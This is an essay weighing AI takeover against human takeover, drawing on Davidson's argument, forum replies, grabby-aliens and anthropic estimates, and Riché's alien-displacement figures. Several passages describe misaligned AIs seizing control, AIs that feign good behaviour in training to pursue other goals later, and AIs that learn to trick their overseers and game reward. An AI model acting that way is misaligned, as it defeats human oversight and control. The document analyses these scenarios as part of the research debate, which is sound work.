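# How alien civilizations and acausal cooperation affect the comparison of AI takeover with human takeover

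## AI takeover, human takeover and why aliens bear on the comparison

An AI takeover is an event in which one or more misaligned AIs gain lasting control of Earth's future. A misaligned AI has goals that differ greatly from those its makers intended. In a human takeover, one person or a small group, called the human ruler, uses AI to gain the same lasting control. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) includes both dangers in its list of ways the next few years could go wrong. One entry covers AI systems that disempower people or harm them on a mass scale. Another covers a few people taking control of the United States or other democracies, either through extreme wealth inequality or by using AI to make a democratic state authoritarian. Such a regime would be a human takeover as defined here only if it lasted and controlled the future of the whole planet.

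The usual comparison is between the expected value of the future given an AI takeover and its expected value given a human takeover. This leaves out how likely each takeover is, which also matters when deciding which one to work against. Assuming that a takeover has happened also changes what one should believe about whoever carried it out, since most people and most AI systems would never try to take over.

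People who make this comparison mostly treat Earth as if it were alone in the universe. Even on that assumption they disagree.

### Davidson's argument

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson leaned towards the view in the title. He published the note with the research organisation Forethought, called it rough, and said he had limited confidence in its methods and conclusions.

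Davidson starts by comparing a randomly chosen human with a typical AI, and expects the AI to come closer to human moral standards. Evolution rewarded people for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and much of their learning within a lifetime rewards it too. By contrast, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and training strengthens whatever earned high ratings, so the model gets a great deal of reward for being helpful, honest and kind. Developers can also monitor a model's conduct, and even its thinking, more closely than any society monitors its members. Davidson judged the models available at the time to be humble, cooperative and more selfless than people.

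That premise dates from January 2025. *Ryan Greenblatt*, Patel's later interview with the chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research, has a segment on recent cases of AIs colluding and deceiving humans.

Davidson himself was unsure that later systems would behave as well. He expected developers to train them mostly in automated environments, on software tasks or games, with automatic reward signals. Such training favours drives like making steady progress, using resources well and skipping whatever the task does not strictly require. An AI that took over with mainly those drives might fill the future with things of almost no value to anyone. He still expected some of the kindness to survive. As a remedy, he proposed training a coding AI inside a simulated company, with colleagues and customers, and sometimes grading it on how it treated them.

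Conditioning on takeover lowers the expected quality of both AI and human values. Davidson pictures one probability distribution for how good an AI's values are and another for a human's. The AI distribution has a higher average, but it is also much wider, because nobody knows what values future systems will have. If only agents with bad enough values seize power, the AIs that do so can have worse values on average than the humans who do. As a made-up example, suppose human values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, AI values follow one with mean 1 and standard deviation 3, and only agents below −1 seize power. The average AI that seizes power then scores about −2.8, compared with about −1.5 for the average human who does, even though the average AI scores higher than the average human.

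Davidson then argues that whether an agent grabs power depends mostly on whether it respects law, property and other people's freedom or, for an AI, on whether it is corrigible, meaning that it lets humans correct it. Its long-term goals matter less, so he rejects a model based on a cut-off on values. An AI takeover would thus be strong evidence that training for corrigibility had failed, but only moderate evidence that training for good values had failed. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* similarly separates an AI's attitude to the world it would rule from its attitude to the acts needed to get there. An AI could like that world and still refuse those acts. Davidson also doubts that an AI would want anything truly alien, because he thinks the world divides into natural high-level concepts that humans and machines both learn.

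People vary enormously in kindness, and Davidson expects a person who seizes the world to be high in the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Such a person might behave somewhat better once in power, since a ruler with fantastic technology has little left to gain from cheating others. That reasoning doesn't apply to sadism or revenge, where cruelty is the aim. An AI with strange goals has no motive to torture anybody for its own sake, and Davidson connects the human motive for cruelty with the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale.

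His last main consideration is competence. He expects humans to make mistakes in contests of commitment and threat, in questions about whether they live in a simulation, and with technologies that make civilization easy to destroy. An AI able to take over would have to be extremely capable, so he expects it to avoid such errors. The summary also mentions acausal trade, an exchange of benefits between agents who never interact, each acting on its prediction of the other. Davidson calls the competence gap "a very big deal", and in the first posted version, *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, he added that a leader's competence often matters more than good values. He concedes, though, that a human who followed AI advice could do equally well. This removes much of the gap, because a human ruler by definition has powerful AI, but the ruler might still ignore its advice.

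Overall, Davidson said he was "honestly leaning" towards AI takeover being less bad than human takeover, though he did not quantify this.

### Replies to Davidson

Many readers objected in the comments under Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong. One, who had spent time at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with extreme suffering, said people there had often discussed the question. The commenter said various LessWrong users had also considered it and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation, for reasons Davidson discusses. The commenter thought that Davidson's arguments, read without the title, pointed towards the same conclusion, with a good deal of uncertainty.

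Several objections concern the goals an AI would acquire. Under reinforcement learning, neural networks often learn a goal that fits the training data but isn't the one the trainers intended. A model meant to spot tumours may learn to spot the rulers that lie next to tumours in the photographs. One commenter saw no reason why such misgeneralized goals should be recognisably human, and expected them to become harder to interpret as systems grow. Another pointed out that this conflated two claims. Davidson had claimed that an AI's goals would be expressible in human concepts, and a goal about rulers is. The first commenter accepted the correction and admitted that the rest of the objection was intuition. Davidson's result is still weaker than he needs, because a goal that is easy to describe can be worthless.

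The same objector argued that almost no competent human wants humanity to die out, whereas many of the goals an AI might end up with would lead to extinction whether or not the AI cared about it. The reply was that no human has ever held enough power to test this claim. Past conquerors needed followers, but a dictator who could replace everyone with AIs, and who preferred their company, might keep few people alive. The objector answered that what people want beyond physical comfort, such as love or submission, mostly involves other people, and that the world can recover only if humans survive. Another commenter supported the objector on the grounds that a human ruler can die or change his mind more easily than a superintelligence can. Someone asked in return why the ruler would not use AI advice to secure his power, starting with the obvious step of becoming immortal.

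The strongest objection comes from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. He thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard, and he expected heavier use of outcome-based reinforcement learning to make it hard. Davidson agreed that the difficulty affects how likely an AI takeover is and asked whether it also affects how bad one would be. Hubinger said it does. Another commenter explained that a sufficiently capable AI will behave well in training whatever its goals, because that is how it gets through training and has a chance to pursue them later. Training would then reward kind and indifferent systems alike, so Davidson's first step could not rely on it to reinforce kindness. In that case, a takeover would be little evidence about the AI's values, since we should have expected them to be bad anyway.

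This objection removes the AI's initial advantage. Davidson derives a moderate update from corrigibility, but that does not help him if his starting estimate was too high. For Earth alone, the ranking depends heavily on how hard alignment is, and nobody in the thread had evidence that could settle that question.

The comparison also depends on which human would take over. One commenter noted that if AI companies guard their models badly, the likely ruler is someone able and willing to rob a large corporation or a government. With tight security, the people in a position to take over would be a better group, and human takeover would compare more favourably with AI takeover.

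### Whose good counts, and what a ruler cares about

One LessWrong user objected that power-seeking humans can have terrible aims for their surroundings but rarely have strong preferences about other galaxies. Most of the universe might therefore go well under a human dictator, with conditions getting worse closer to the dictator. Others disagreed, arguing that many people hold ugly political beliefs about how everybody ought to live, and that even a purely selfish ruler would have a reason to send out self-replicating probes and store all the matter within reach, to stay alive for as long as physics allows.

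Impartial value, sometimes called cosmopolitan value, is a standard for judging outcomes that counts benefits without favouring humans or Earth, so the welfare of aliens and artificial minds counts too. A ruler's own values may differ from this standard, and they can be local or universe-wide. Local values concern only things close to the holder, such as personal comfort or status. Universe-wide values concern what happens everywhere, including in places the holder can never physically affect. Many ethical theories are universe-wide. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* explains that suffering is bad for the one who suffers wherever and whenever it takes place, even in worlds from which no information can ever reach us.

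Universe-wide values are not necessarily good. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are, has universe-wide values but may do nothing of impartial worth. A dictator who wants a palace has local values. The distinction matters a great deal when we consider distant civilizations, because a ruler with purely local values has nothing to gain from events it will never see.

### A prisoner's dilemma with a near-copy

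Whether it makes sense to cooperate with someone forever out of reach depends on how one thinks choices should be judged. Causal decision theorists judge a choice only by its effects. Evidential decision theorists judge it by what one should expect given that one makes it, including what the choice indicates about similar agents.

*Can you control the past* describes a case in which the two differ. An AI system wants money only for itself and doesn't care about its copies. The authorities copy it and move the copy far away. The AI and its copy then face a prisoner's dilemma. Each has 1 unit, which it can keep or give up so that the other receives 10. If both give, each ends with 10, and if both keep, each ends with 1. If only one gives, it ends with nothing and the other ends with 11. They can't communicate, and neither learns the other's choice before making its own.

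A causal decision theorist keeps the unit, because nothing done here affects what the copy does, so giving would lose 1 unit and gain nothing. An evidential decision theorist treats their own choice as evidence of what the other agent will choose, because the two are alike. Let *p* be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, and assume for simplicity that *p* is the same for giving and keeping. Giving then yields 10*p* units in expectation. Keeping yields 11 − 10*p*, since the keeper ends up with 1 unit if the other keeps and 11 if the other gives. Giving is better whenever *p* exceeds 0.55. For a perfect copy receiving identical inputs, *p* is 1, so the evidential decision theorist expects 10 units from giving and 1 from keeping.

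With a near-copy, giving raises the probability that the other gives by 2*p* − 1. This is the acausal influence of one choice on the other, meaning how strongly it is evidence about the choice of an agent it cannot physically affect. At *p* = 0.5 the influence is zero and both theories recommend keeping. At an influence of 0.1, the expected gain equals what the giver gives up, since a tenth of 10 is 1. The more the other side gains from the same sacrifice, the less influence is needed, so even a faint resemblance can be enough when a small sacrifice helps the other side a lot.

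Philosophers have not settled which decision theory is right. Arif Ahmed and Adam Elga have challenged causal decision theory with a dilemma based on deterministic laws of nature, and Fusco defends the theory against them in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*. Cooperation with a sufficiently similar opponent is called superrationality, a term Oesterheld takes from Douglas Hofstadter. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* extends the idea to inhabitants of other civilizations in a very large universe. An agent gains from a distant civilization's help only if the agent has universe-wide values, because nothing that civilization does will ever arrive here. The money game doesn't need this premise, since the copy's 10 units arrive in the giver's own account.

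### Three routes by which other civilizations enter

Aliens can affect the comparison because a civilization that spreads from Earth takes space and matter that another civilization would otherwise have used. From an impartial point of view, this displacement is a loss or a gain depending on what the other civilization would have done with those resources. An empty future under a paperclip maximizer is worse if aliens would have put the same galaxies to good use, and less bad if the AI never spreads from Earth and leaves those galaxies free.

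Expanding civilizations may also meet physically and trade, fight or threaten each other, so the character of Earth's ruler would matter to aliens too. Davidson's worries about sadism and mishandled threats apply here, with more potential victims.

The remaining case is civilizations too far away for any signal or ship to pass between them and Earth. A ruler could deal with them only acausally, through acausal trade or evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* describes ECL as acting to benefit the values of those whose decisions may correlate with one's own. Either kind of cooperation could lead a ruler to use some of Earth's resources for values other than the ruler's, even after a takeover that looks worthless from Earth.

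## How much of the reachable universe other civilizations would claim

A ruler on Earth can displace aliens only if some exist in the reachable universe, the region that a civilization starting from Earth could still physically reach despite cosmic expansion. Tristan Cook puts this region at about 4.5% of the volume of the observable universe in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022). Nobody has yet seen a space-faring civilization, meaning a biological or artificial civilization that spreads to other stars and uses their resources. Estimates of how many there are therefore rely on indirect evidence, mainly the timing of life on Earth and the lack of visible alien activity.

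### The grabby aliens model

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, modelled "grabby" civilizations, which expand in every direction at a constant speed, visibly change the space they occupy and stop only where they meet one another. We see an empty sky, so we cannot have arisen inside a grabby civilization's territory. The model has three free parameters: how steeply the chance of advanced life rises with time, the timescale on which it rises, and the speed of expansion.

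The steepness comes from an idea that the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. Getting from dead matter to a civilization may require several "hard steps", each of which would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are *n* hard steps, the chance of finishing them all within time *T* is proportional to *T* to the power *n*. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance.

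Earth's history gives a rough estimate of the number of hard steps. On the rare planets where life completes all of them in time, the steps take about equally long on average, however difficult each one was, and the time left at the end averages about the same. Earth's window for complex life is roughly 5.4 billion years. About 1.1 billion of those remain, which suggests about four hard steps, while life first appeared after about 0.4 billion, which suggests about twelve. Hanson and colleagues take 6 as a conservative middle value for the exponent of the power law and 3 to 12 as the plausible range.

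A power this high makes humanity look strangely early. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some lasting two thousand times as long. If planets around these stars can host advanced life, the power law makes it much more likely to arise on those that stay habitable longest, so most of it should appear long after today. With six hard steps, humanity falls within roughly the first tenth of arrivals even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years. If some planets stay habitable for over a trillion years, humanity falls within the first 1% on nearly every setting the researchers tried.

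Hanson and colleagues explain humanity's early appearance by proposing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, so any civilization that finds it empty must have arrived before they did. The main rival explanation is that planets around small, long-lived stars are uninhabitable, for example because of stellar flares or because one side always faces the star. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes advanced life must follow a path much like Earth's. Ocean worlds, which are common, would escape most of these problems.

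To set the timescale, the researchers treat today's date as a random draw from the dates on which grabby civilizations begin. This assumes that our descendants have some chance of founding one within about ten million years, and that our place and time are not unusual among such origins. The researchers estimate the expansion speed from the fact that we see no grabby civilizations in the sky. In the model, these civilizations already hold a third to a half of all space at a typical origin date. If they expanded slowly, we should see their territories as patches much larger than the full Moon. If they expand at close to the speed of light, they arrive soon after the light that would reveal them, so most of those we could see would already be here. Speeds below about a third of lightspeed are hard to reconcile with the empty sky, and the researchers conclude that grabby aliens expand at more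 than half of lightspeed.

Together these estimates imply that grabby civilizations control 40–50% of the universe's volume now, and that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. About one arises per million galaxies. If our descendants expanded, they would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. If these estimates are right, a human ruler or a misaligned AI would find the Milky Way and a vast region around it unclaimed. If it didn't expand, grabby civilizations would take most of that region.

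Hanson and colleagues call their model "plausibly over-simplified", and one specific worry is its premise that expansion is visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without harvesting energy on the scale of whole galaxies, so the empty sky is evidence that loud galactic civilizations are rare or absent, but not evidence against quiet expansion. Hanson and colleagues had allowed for something similar. If alien territory looks only subtly different, they can no longer infer the speed of expansion from the sky, but the rest of the model holds as long as we would notice being inside such a territory. Quiet civilizations would still displace others, because they use up matter too, and some of the galaxies that look free may already be claimed.

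### The case that we are alone

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that we shouldn't be surprised to see no sign of alien civilizations. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between this absence and the huge number of places where civilizations could arise. People usually estimate the number of civilizations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate of star formation, the fraction of habitable planets on which life starts and the average lifetime of a detectable civilization. Sandberg and colleagues think the mistake is to use a single best guess for each factor, as people normally do.

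"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a toy example to show how point estimates can understate the chance that a galaxy is empty. In the example, the chance of a civilization around any one star is the product of nine unknown factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to the midpoint of 0.1 gives one chance in a billion per star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means about 100 civilizations, and the chance of finding none is about 4 × 10^−44. If each factor is instead drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because several factors can be low at once, which makes their product tiny.

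In "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox", most of the uncertainty in the full Drake equation comes from how often life starts. The paper centres that rate on one origin per habitable planet, which is generous, but gives it a spread of 50 orders of magnitude. The resulting distribution for the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy has a mean of 27 million but a median of only 0.32. It gives a 52% chance that we are alone in the Milky Way and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

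Taking the silence into account raises both numbers by an amount that depends on the evidence used. A fruitless search of a thousand stars raises them only slightly, to 53% and 39%. The apparent lack of any past settlement in our part of the galaxy raises them to 99.6% and 85%. Sandberg and colleagues warn that settlement is hard to fit into the Drake equation, which assumes a steady state, and the higher numbers also assume that settlers would be detectable.

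These probabilities differ somewhat from the ones a ruler on Earth would want to know. The reachable universe is much smaller than the observable one, so we are more likely to have it to ourselves. But the Drake equation counts civilizations that exist at the same time, and one that arises in five billion years could still take galaxies that Earth had left alone. An older civilization that began outside our reachable region could also expand into it.

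Toby Ord wrote in 2023 that he thinks it "more likely that we are alone in the affectable universe", his term for the reachable universe, but that the alternative was still quite plausible and worth analysing. He wrote this in an exchange with the philosopher William MacAskill, which Maxime Riché quotes in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025).

### What our own existence tells us

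Sandberg and colleagues draw no special conclusion from our existence. Philosophers disagree about whether one should. Two of the main proposals in anthropics, the study of how to reason from one's own existence, give very different estimates of how crowded the universe is.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives a hypothesis weight in proportion to the number of observers in our situation that it implies. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely, but civilizations are a thousand times more common under the first. In a large enough universe, the first implies about a thousand times as many people with exactly our evidence, so SIA makes it about a thousand times as probable as the second. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) instead has us reason as if we were randomly chosen from some class of actual observers, such as everyone in an intelligent civilization. Under SSA, a hypothesis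 gains weight if it makes observers like us more typical of that class, not merely because it implies more observers.

In *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019), Lukas Finnveden applied SIA to probability distributions close to those of Sandberg and colleagues. SIA raises the estimated density of civilizations, but if they were too common, at least one would have reached our galaxy by now. The estimate therefore falls in a fairly narrow range, just below the density at which our not having met anyone becomes incredible. Assuming that probes travel at 80% of lightspeed, Finnveden found that other civilizations would, in expectation, already have colonised 95% of the reachable universe by the time travellers from Earth arrived. Others would eventually reach about 70% of the remaining 5% if Earth did not, so only about 1.5% of the reachable universe would stay empty without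 Earth's expansion.

Finnveden also argued that one can reject SIA and still act as if it were true. If a thousand distant copies of a person face the same decision, they will all decide alike, and an evidential decision theorist counts the results of all their choices. A choice then matters a thousand times as much if civilizations are common, so someone who wants as much total good as possible should act as though civilizations are common. Under anthropic decision theory (ADT), which Cook also uses, one similarly chooses the policy that is best for everyone who reasons the same way.

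SIA and ADT can disagree, as a commenter under *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* pointed out. Suppose that on one theory Earth is certain to have life and no other planet has any, while on another every planet has a 50% chance of having life. SIA favours the first theory by two to one because it makes our existence twice as likely. ADT combined with total utilitarianism, which values total welfare regardless of how many people share it, gives much more weight to the second theory, because many more agents who reason as we do would exist if it were true, even though their worlds are unlike Earth.

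Cook applied several of these approaches to one model, which extends Hanson's and uses a prior similar to one that Sandberg and colleagues drew from the literature. With SIA, or with a non-causal decision theory and total utilitarianism, one should be almost certain that there are many grabby civilizations in our future light cone, the region of space and time that signals from Earth can still reach. With SSA, or with a non-causal decision theory and average utilitarianism, one should be about 85% confident that there are none. The Center on Long-Term Risk presents the second result as a rejection of Hanson's conclusion, since Hanson and colleagues had relied on SSA without saying so.

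That 85% depends heavily on the long-lived stars. If one is certain that their planets can support advanced life, SSA also makes grabby neighbours likely, because humanity would otherwise be too early to be typical. If their planets are barren, humanity is not unusually early, and no deadline is needed to explain when it appeared. Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Cook therefore depends on whether these planets can support advanced life, which telescopes could one day help to settle.

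Cook's two sample worlds show that the estimated share also depends on what the estimate is for. The world that best fits the observations has about 7,000 grabby civilizations in each volume the size of the observable universe. In that world, a grabby civilization from Earth would control only about 0.1% of our future light cone, and only about 2.5% of civilizations like ours would become grabby. A total utilitarian using ADT should instead bet on a world with only about 150 grabby civilizations in the same volume, where one from Earth would reach 31% of our future light cone. That world fits the evidence less well, but our actions matter more in it because our descendants would control more.

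### Riché's 84% estimate

Riché used these models to estimate the share of Earth's potential resources that other civilizations would take anyway, with a best guess of 84%. A forum series that began in early 2025 proposes the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis, which holds that when making decisions, we should assume that space-faring civilizations will claim most of the resources humanity's own would have claimed, whether or not humanity founds one.

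The calculation has three inputs for each possible density of civilizations. *P* is how probable that density is. *M* is the fraction of an Earth civilization's resources that would stay unclaimed if it never existed. *W* is how much the decision matters at that density, measured by the resources that would go to the civilizations whose choices one counts. The share others recover is then

1 − (∑ *P* × *W* × *M*) / (∑ *P* × *W*).

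The result depends almost entirely on *W*, as a made-up case shows. Suppose two worlds are equally probable. In the first, Earth is alone and can take the whole reachable universe, which would stay empty if Earth never expanded, so *M* is 1. In the second, Earth can take 5% of the region, and only a tenth of that share would stay empty without it, so *M* is 0.1. Someone who counts only Earth's own resources gives the worlds weights of 1 and 0.05, and finds that others would recover about 4%. But suppose the second world also has a thousand times as many civilizations exactly like ours, and their resources count as well. The weights become 1 and 50, and others recover about 88%. The probability that Earth is alone was one half in both calculations. Riché's 84% is also a weighted average, so one can accept it and still think that we may well be alone.

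Counting those copies is the step that needs evidential decision theory, or something like it. Riché uses what the series describes as the theory's weakest form, in which one's choice determines what exact copies do but gives no evidence about what anyone else does. Riché took the density of civilizations and the unclaimed fraction from published work and ran no new simulations. Measuring an area on one of Cook's plots gave an unclaimed fraction of about 16%, so others would recover about 84%. In Finnveden's model, which Riché regards as the conservative choice, others recover 64%, slightly less than the 70% in Finnveden's own summary. Counting copies by number instead of by resources raises the figure from Cook's model from 84% to 90%.

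A causal decision theorist gets a very different answer. Riché gives only rough upper limits, about 50% with Cook's distribution and about 1% with Finnveden's, and concludes that a causal decision theorist can probably ignore the hypothesis. The limits differ because, before any anthropic adjustment, Cook's prior puts about half its probability on fewer than three civilizations per reachable universe, while Finnveden's puts 99% there.

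Riché's case for causal decision theorists leaves out those who accept SIA. In the made-up example, SIA makes the crowded world a thousand times more probable, so a causal decision theorist who counts only Earth's own resources again gets weights of 1 and 50 and finds that others recover 88%. The low estimates therefore require both rejecting evidential reasoning about copies and refusing to treat one's existence as evidence that civilizations are common. Someone who accepts both SIA and evidential reasoning would count the copies twice by using them together.

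Riché also argues that people who are unsure which decision theory is right should act on the answer evidential decision theory gives, because the copies may be so numerous that they outweigh everything else in the calculation, however little credence one gives the theory. Riché admits that this way of combining theories is not fully rigorous. It would also let a theory that someone thinks is almost certainly false decide the matter because its stakes are so large.

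Some of Riché's further adjustments raise the estimate and others lower it. The share rises if a choice is also evidence about civilizations that merely resemble ours, because possible worlds with many civilizations then get more weight. The possibility that a second intelligent species evolves on Earth in the one to two billion years it has left also raises the share, though hardly at all if an AI takes over and stays in charge. But other civilizations might arrive billions of years later than Earth's ships would have, after many of the brighter stars had burned out. Riché's speculative allowance for this lowers the share from 84% to about 79%.

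The 84% applies to whichever ruler expands, AI or human. If a misaligned AI spread through space and a human ruler stayed on Earth, about 84 of every 100 galaxies the AI took would otherwise have gone to other civilizations. If both would expand equally far, they would displace other civilizations equally, so displacement alone gives no reason to prefer either takeover. Whether the aliens would have used those galaxies as well as the ruler would is a separate question.

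### If nobody else is in reach

If no other civilization ever arises in the reachable universe or expands into it, the share that others recover is zero, and every galaxy that Earth's ruler leaves alone stays empty. An AI that never left Earth would waste those galaxies as much as one that filled them with worthless things. Earth's ruler, human or AI, would have no one out there to displace, fight or trade with. The Earth-alone comparison, including Davidson's arguments and the objections to them, would not change, and what happened to the whole reachable universe would depend on who won.

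Arguments about cooperation with civilizations beyond reach would still hold if there were none within reach, because they depend on the universe being large. Center on Long-Term Risk notes that observations suggest space is flat or nearly so, which implies that the universe is either infinite or very big. A civilization so rare that it appears only once in the observable universe would still appear repeatedly in an infinite one. Cook cites the physicist Max Tegmark's estimate that an exact copy of you exists about 10^(10^29) metres away.

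The existence of exact copies requires stronger assumptions than the existence of distant aliens. Riché concedes that exact copies should not exist if the universe is finite and some of its starting conditions could vary continuously, since no two regions would then match perfectly. Without exact copies, the weakest form of evidential reasoning would not apply and the 84% would have no basis, even though distant civilizations that resemble ours might still exist.

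## What is lost or gained when expansion from Earth displaces aliens

Riché's 84% leaves open whether other civilizations would use the galaxies better or worse than the AI or human ruler who displaced them.

### What aliens would do with the same galaxies

Since nobody has observed an alien civilization, one option is to assume that ours is about average. Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* calls this the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis: per unit of resources, a space-faring civilization from Earth would create about as much value in expectation as other space-faring civilizations. Riché gives two reasons it might be true. We know so little about the far future that learning whether a civilization descends from humans may barely change our estimate of its value. Space-faring civilizations may also resemble one another because they have all undergone severe selection.

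*The convergent path to the stars*, a later part of the same series, describes how that selection might work. A civilization gets into space only after a series of contests between biochemistries, species on a planet, political systems and economies, and finally AIs, and the winner of each contest takes nearly everything. Each contest leaves less variety, and evolution and economic pressure may push the winners towards similar minds and moral codes. Riché claims that aliens are more constrained than people assume, though not that they would share our values. He also argues that an impartial observer who admits how little we know has no good reason to move far from the assumption that Earth is typical. His speculative guess is that other civilizations would produce 95–99% as much value per unit of resources as ours.

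*Alien counterfactuals* starts from the same assumption, for want of good evidence against it. Even modest evidence should therefore be enough to change it, and people have offered some on both sides. Brian Tomasik, whom Riché quotes, thinks humans are plausibly more compassionate than whatever species might replace them. Humans value compassion a lot, and a species picked at random probably values something else more. Simon Knutsson objected that any species able to colonize space must be good at cooperating. Tomasik answered that it could hold itself together through authoritarian rule or fierce loyalty to its own group. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom Riché also quotes, weighs humanity's record of widening moral concern against factory farming, genocide and an unusual amount of planned aggression for a primate, but thinks no argument on this question is likely to be robust because we have a sample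 of one.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, favor a human future over an alien one. They judge outcomes by "reflected preferences", the preferences people would have after ideal reflection. These probably depend on human culture and brain structure, so our descendants are more likely to share them than aliens are. This gives humans a reason to prefer a human future, but whether the reason is impartial depends on whether one thinks there is any standard beyond what reflective humans would endorse.

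Their case that the human future is good is less secure. When they extrapolated today's world into space, with its people, farmed animals and wild animals, the result was positive if they weighted each animal by its number of neurons and negative if they used the square root of that number. The square root gives more weight to the vast numbers of small wild animals, whose lives may be mostly bad. They put more trust in a general argument that powerful agents will probably value some of the things we value or things we are indifferent to, and that it would be a strange coincidence if they valued exactly what we think is bad. This argument applies to aliens too, so it gives some reason to expect alien futures to be better than nothing.

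One commenter found Civ-Similarity implausible because people can steer humanity's future towards the outcomes they judge best but can't steer an alien civilization's. The commenter also thought steering is very valuable because the best futures are far better than the middling ones. Riché replied that the hypothesis compares the expected value of two kinds of civilization, not how much anyone can change either. Both points can be right. The objection is a good reason to work on humanity's future now, but it is much weaker after a takeover, when only the ruler can steer the future.

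William MacAskill was more open to the idea. In the 2023 exchange with Toby Ord, he wrote that one could reasonably assign a 90% probability to aliens eventually settling the places we would have settled, and think their civilizations about as valuable as one from Earth. On that view, preventing human extinction affects how the galaxies are used rather than whether anybody uses them.

Civ-Similarity and the claim that others would take most of the space anyway together imply that little is lost if Earth never founds a space-faring civilization. Riché calls this the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis. Riché multiplies the 84% by a cautious 90% for similarity and gets roughly 75%. On that estimate, if humanity died out, the reachable universe would still hold about three quarters of the value expected if humanity survived. Preventing a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that would kill everyone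 would therefore do only a quarter as much for the distant future as people who ignore aliens believe.

However, Civ-Similarity compares civilizations before anyone knows how they turn out. Humanity's average covers futures in which people align their AI and govern themselves well and futures in which they do neither, and the average for aliens covers a similar mixture. If a misaligned AI or a dictator takes over Earth, we learn that our civilization has ended up in one of the worse futures, but we learn much less about other civilizations. So even someone who fully accepts Civ-Similarity should expect the average alien civilization to use a galaxy better than the winner of a takeover here, unless they think takeovers are no worse than what normally happens.

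### Aliens compared with a misaligned AI

Estimates of how much better are guesses. In 2022 an alignment researcher who expected humanity to lose control of AI by default wrote a long comparison of futures, with probabilities the researcher called very rough. The researcher ranked highest a future in which a friendly superintelligence carries out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wish they were. Next came humans who somehow never build superintelligence, then a random alien species that gets its own extrapolated wishes, and last a misaligned AI. The researcher had a vague intuition that value drops by a large factor at each step.

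The researcher ranked aliens above a misaligned AI because of how each would get its goals. Evolution selects for whatever survives and multiplies over many generations, and the resulting drives, such as care for offspring, may partly overlap with ours. Developers select an AI for being good at whatever tasks make it capable soonest, and the researcher thought the drives this produces were much less likely to include anything humans care about. Overlap also carries a risk, because aliens who are conscious and care about conscious experience could fill space with happiness but could also be sadists. The researcher guessed that overlap does more good than harm, and that alien futures worse than an empty universe are fairly rare.

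Someone who counts only welfare has reason to doubt this ranking. The researcher put odds of two or three to one against many advanced alien species being conscious, and thought misaligned AIs were even less likely to be. On this guess, the most common kind of alien would build complex and interesting things without feeling anything. The researcher thought humanity might, on reflection, much prefer a universe full of such creatures to an empty one, but a utilitarian would consider both worthless because nobody in them feels anything.

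One forum commenter would be "reasonably happy" to turn the universe over to aliens, and valued that at 50–90% of human control. The main thing lowering the figure was uncertainty about alien values, such as how many aliens are sadistic or lack empathy. For AIs that end up taking over, the commenter's estimate was 10–30%. The commenter reasoned that aliens are in a position somewhat like ours, so we should be fairly willing to swap places with them, and that this intuition applies less well to AIs. A takeover is also strong evidence that the developers failed to give the AI the values they wanted. The commenter described a case somewhat worse than the typical one they expected, in which an AI first learned to predict vast amounts of low-quality web text and its developers then selected it by results, so that it became good at tricking its overseers and pursued reward ruthlessly.

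Another participant thought this preference for aliens was bizarre and suspected a bias towards evolved or biological beings. They argued that AIs learn from human data and that the people who build them will try hard to align them, whereas nothing pushes aliens towards our values. Preferring aliens to AIs would be a bit like preferring them to our own genetically engineered descendants. Evolution also rewards deception. People often mislead each other about their motives, and many would probably rule the world differently from how they say they would. The first commenter replied that an AI may resemble the corporations people create as much as the children they raise, and that nobody assumes an automated company spreading through space and maximizing something like profit would be doing anything worthwhile.

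The two disagreed mostly about aliens and were closer on AI than they sounded. The sceptic put the value of unaligned AIs built tomorrow at 15% of that of aligned ones built tomorrow, which falls inside the other's range. The sceptic gave no number for aliens but thought it highly unlikely that AIs would be more foreign to our values than real aliens. Neither claimed to have studied the question in depth. The commenter who gave the ranges had spent about one day on it, and guessed that the people worth deferring to had together spent less than three years of full-time work on it.

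In these comparisons, the alignment researcher took the human option to mean humanity as a whole. The commenter took it to mean something like the present institutions of Western countries and AI companies, which would use AI to reflect before deciding what to do with the universe. Neither gave a figure for a human dictator who has seized the world.

### Adding up the galaxies

These guesses can go into a simple sum. Take the space that a civilization from Earth could claim before it ran into others, and let

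- *e* be the share of it that the power on Earth takes,
- *v* be the value that power creates per unit of space,
- *s* be the fraction of the rest that aliens would settle,
- *a* be the value aliens create per unit of space.

On a scale where empty space is worth 0 and a unit under good human control is worth 1, the total is

*e*·*v* + *s*·(1 − *e*)·*a*.

If a misaligned AI and a human ruler would take the same share, the alien term is the same for both and cancels, so the comparison depends only on *v*.

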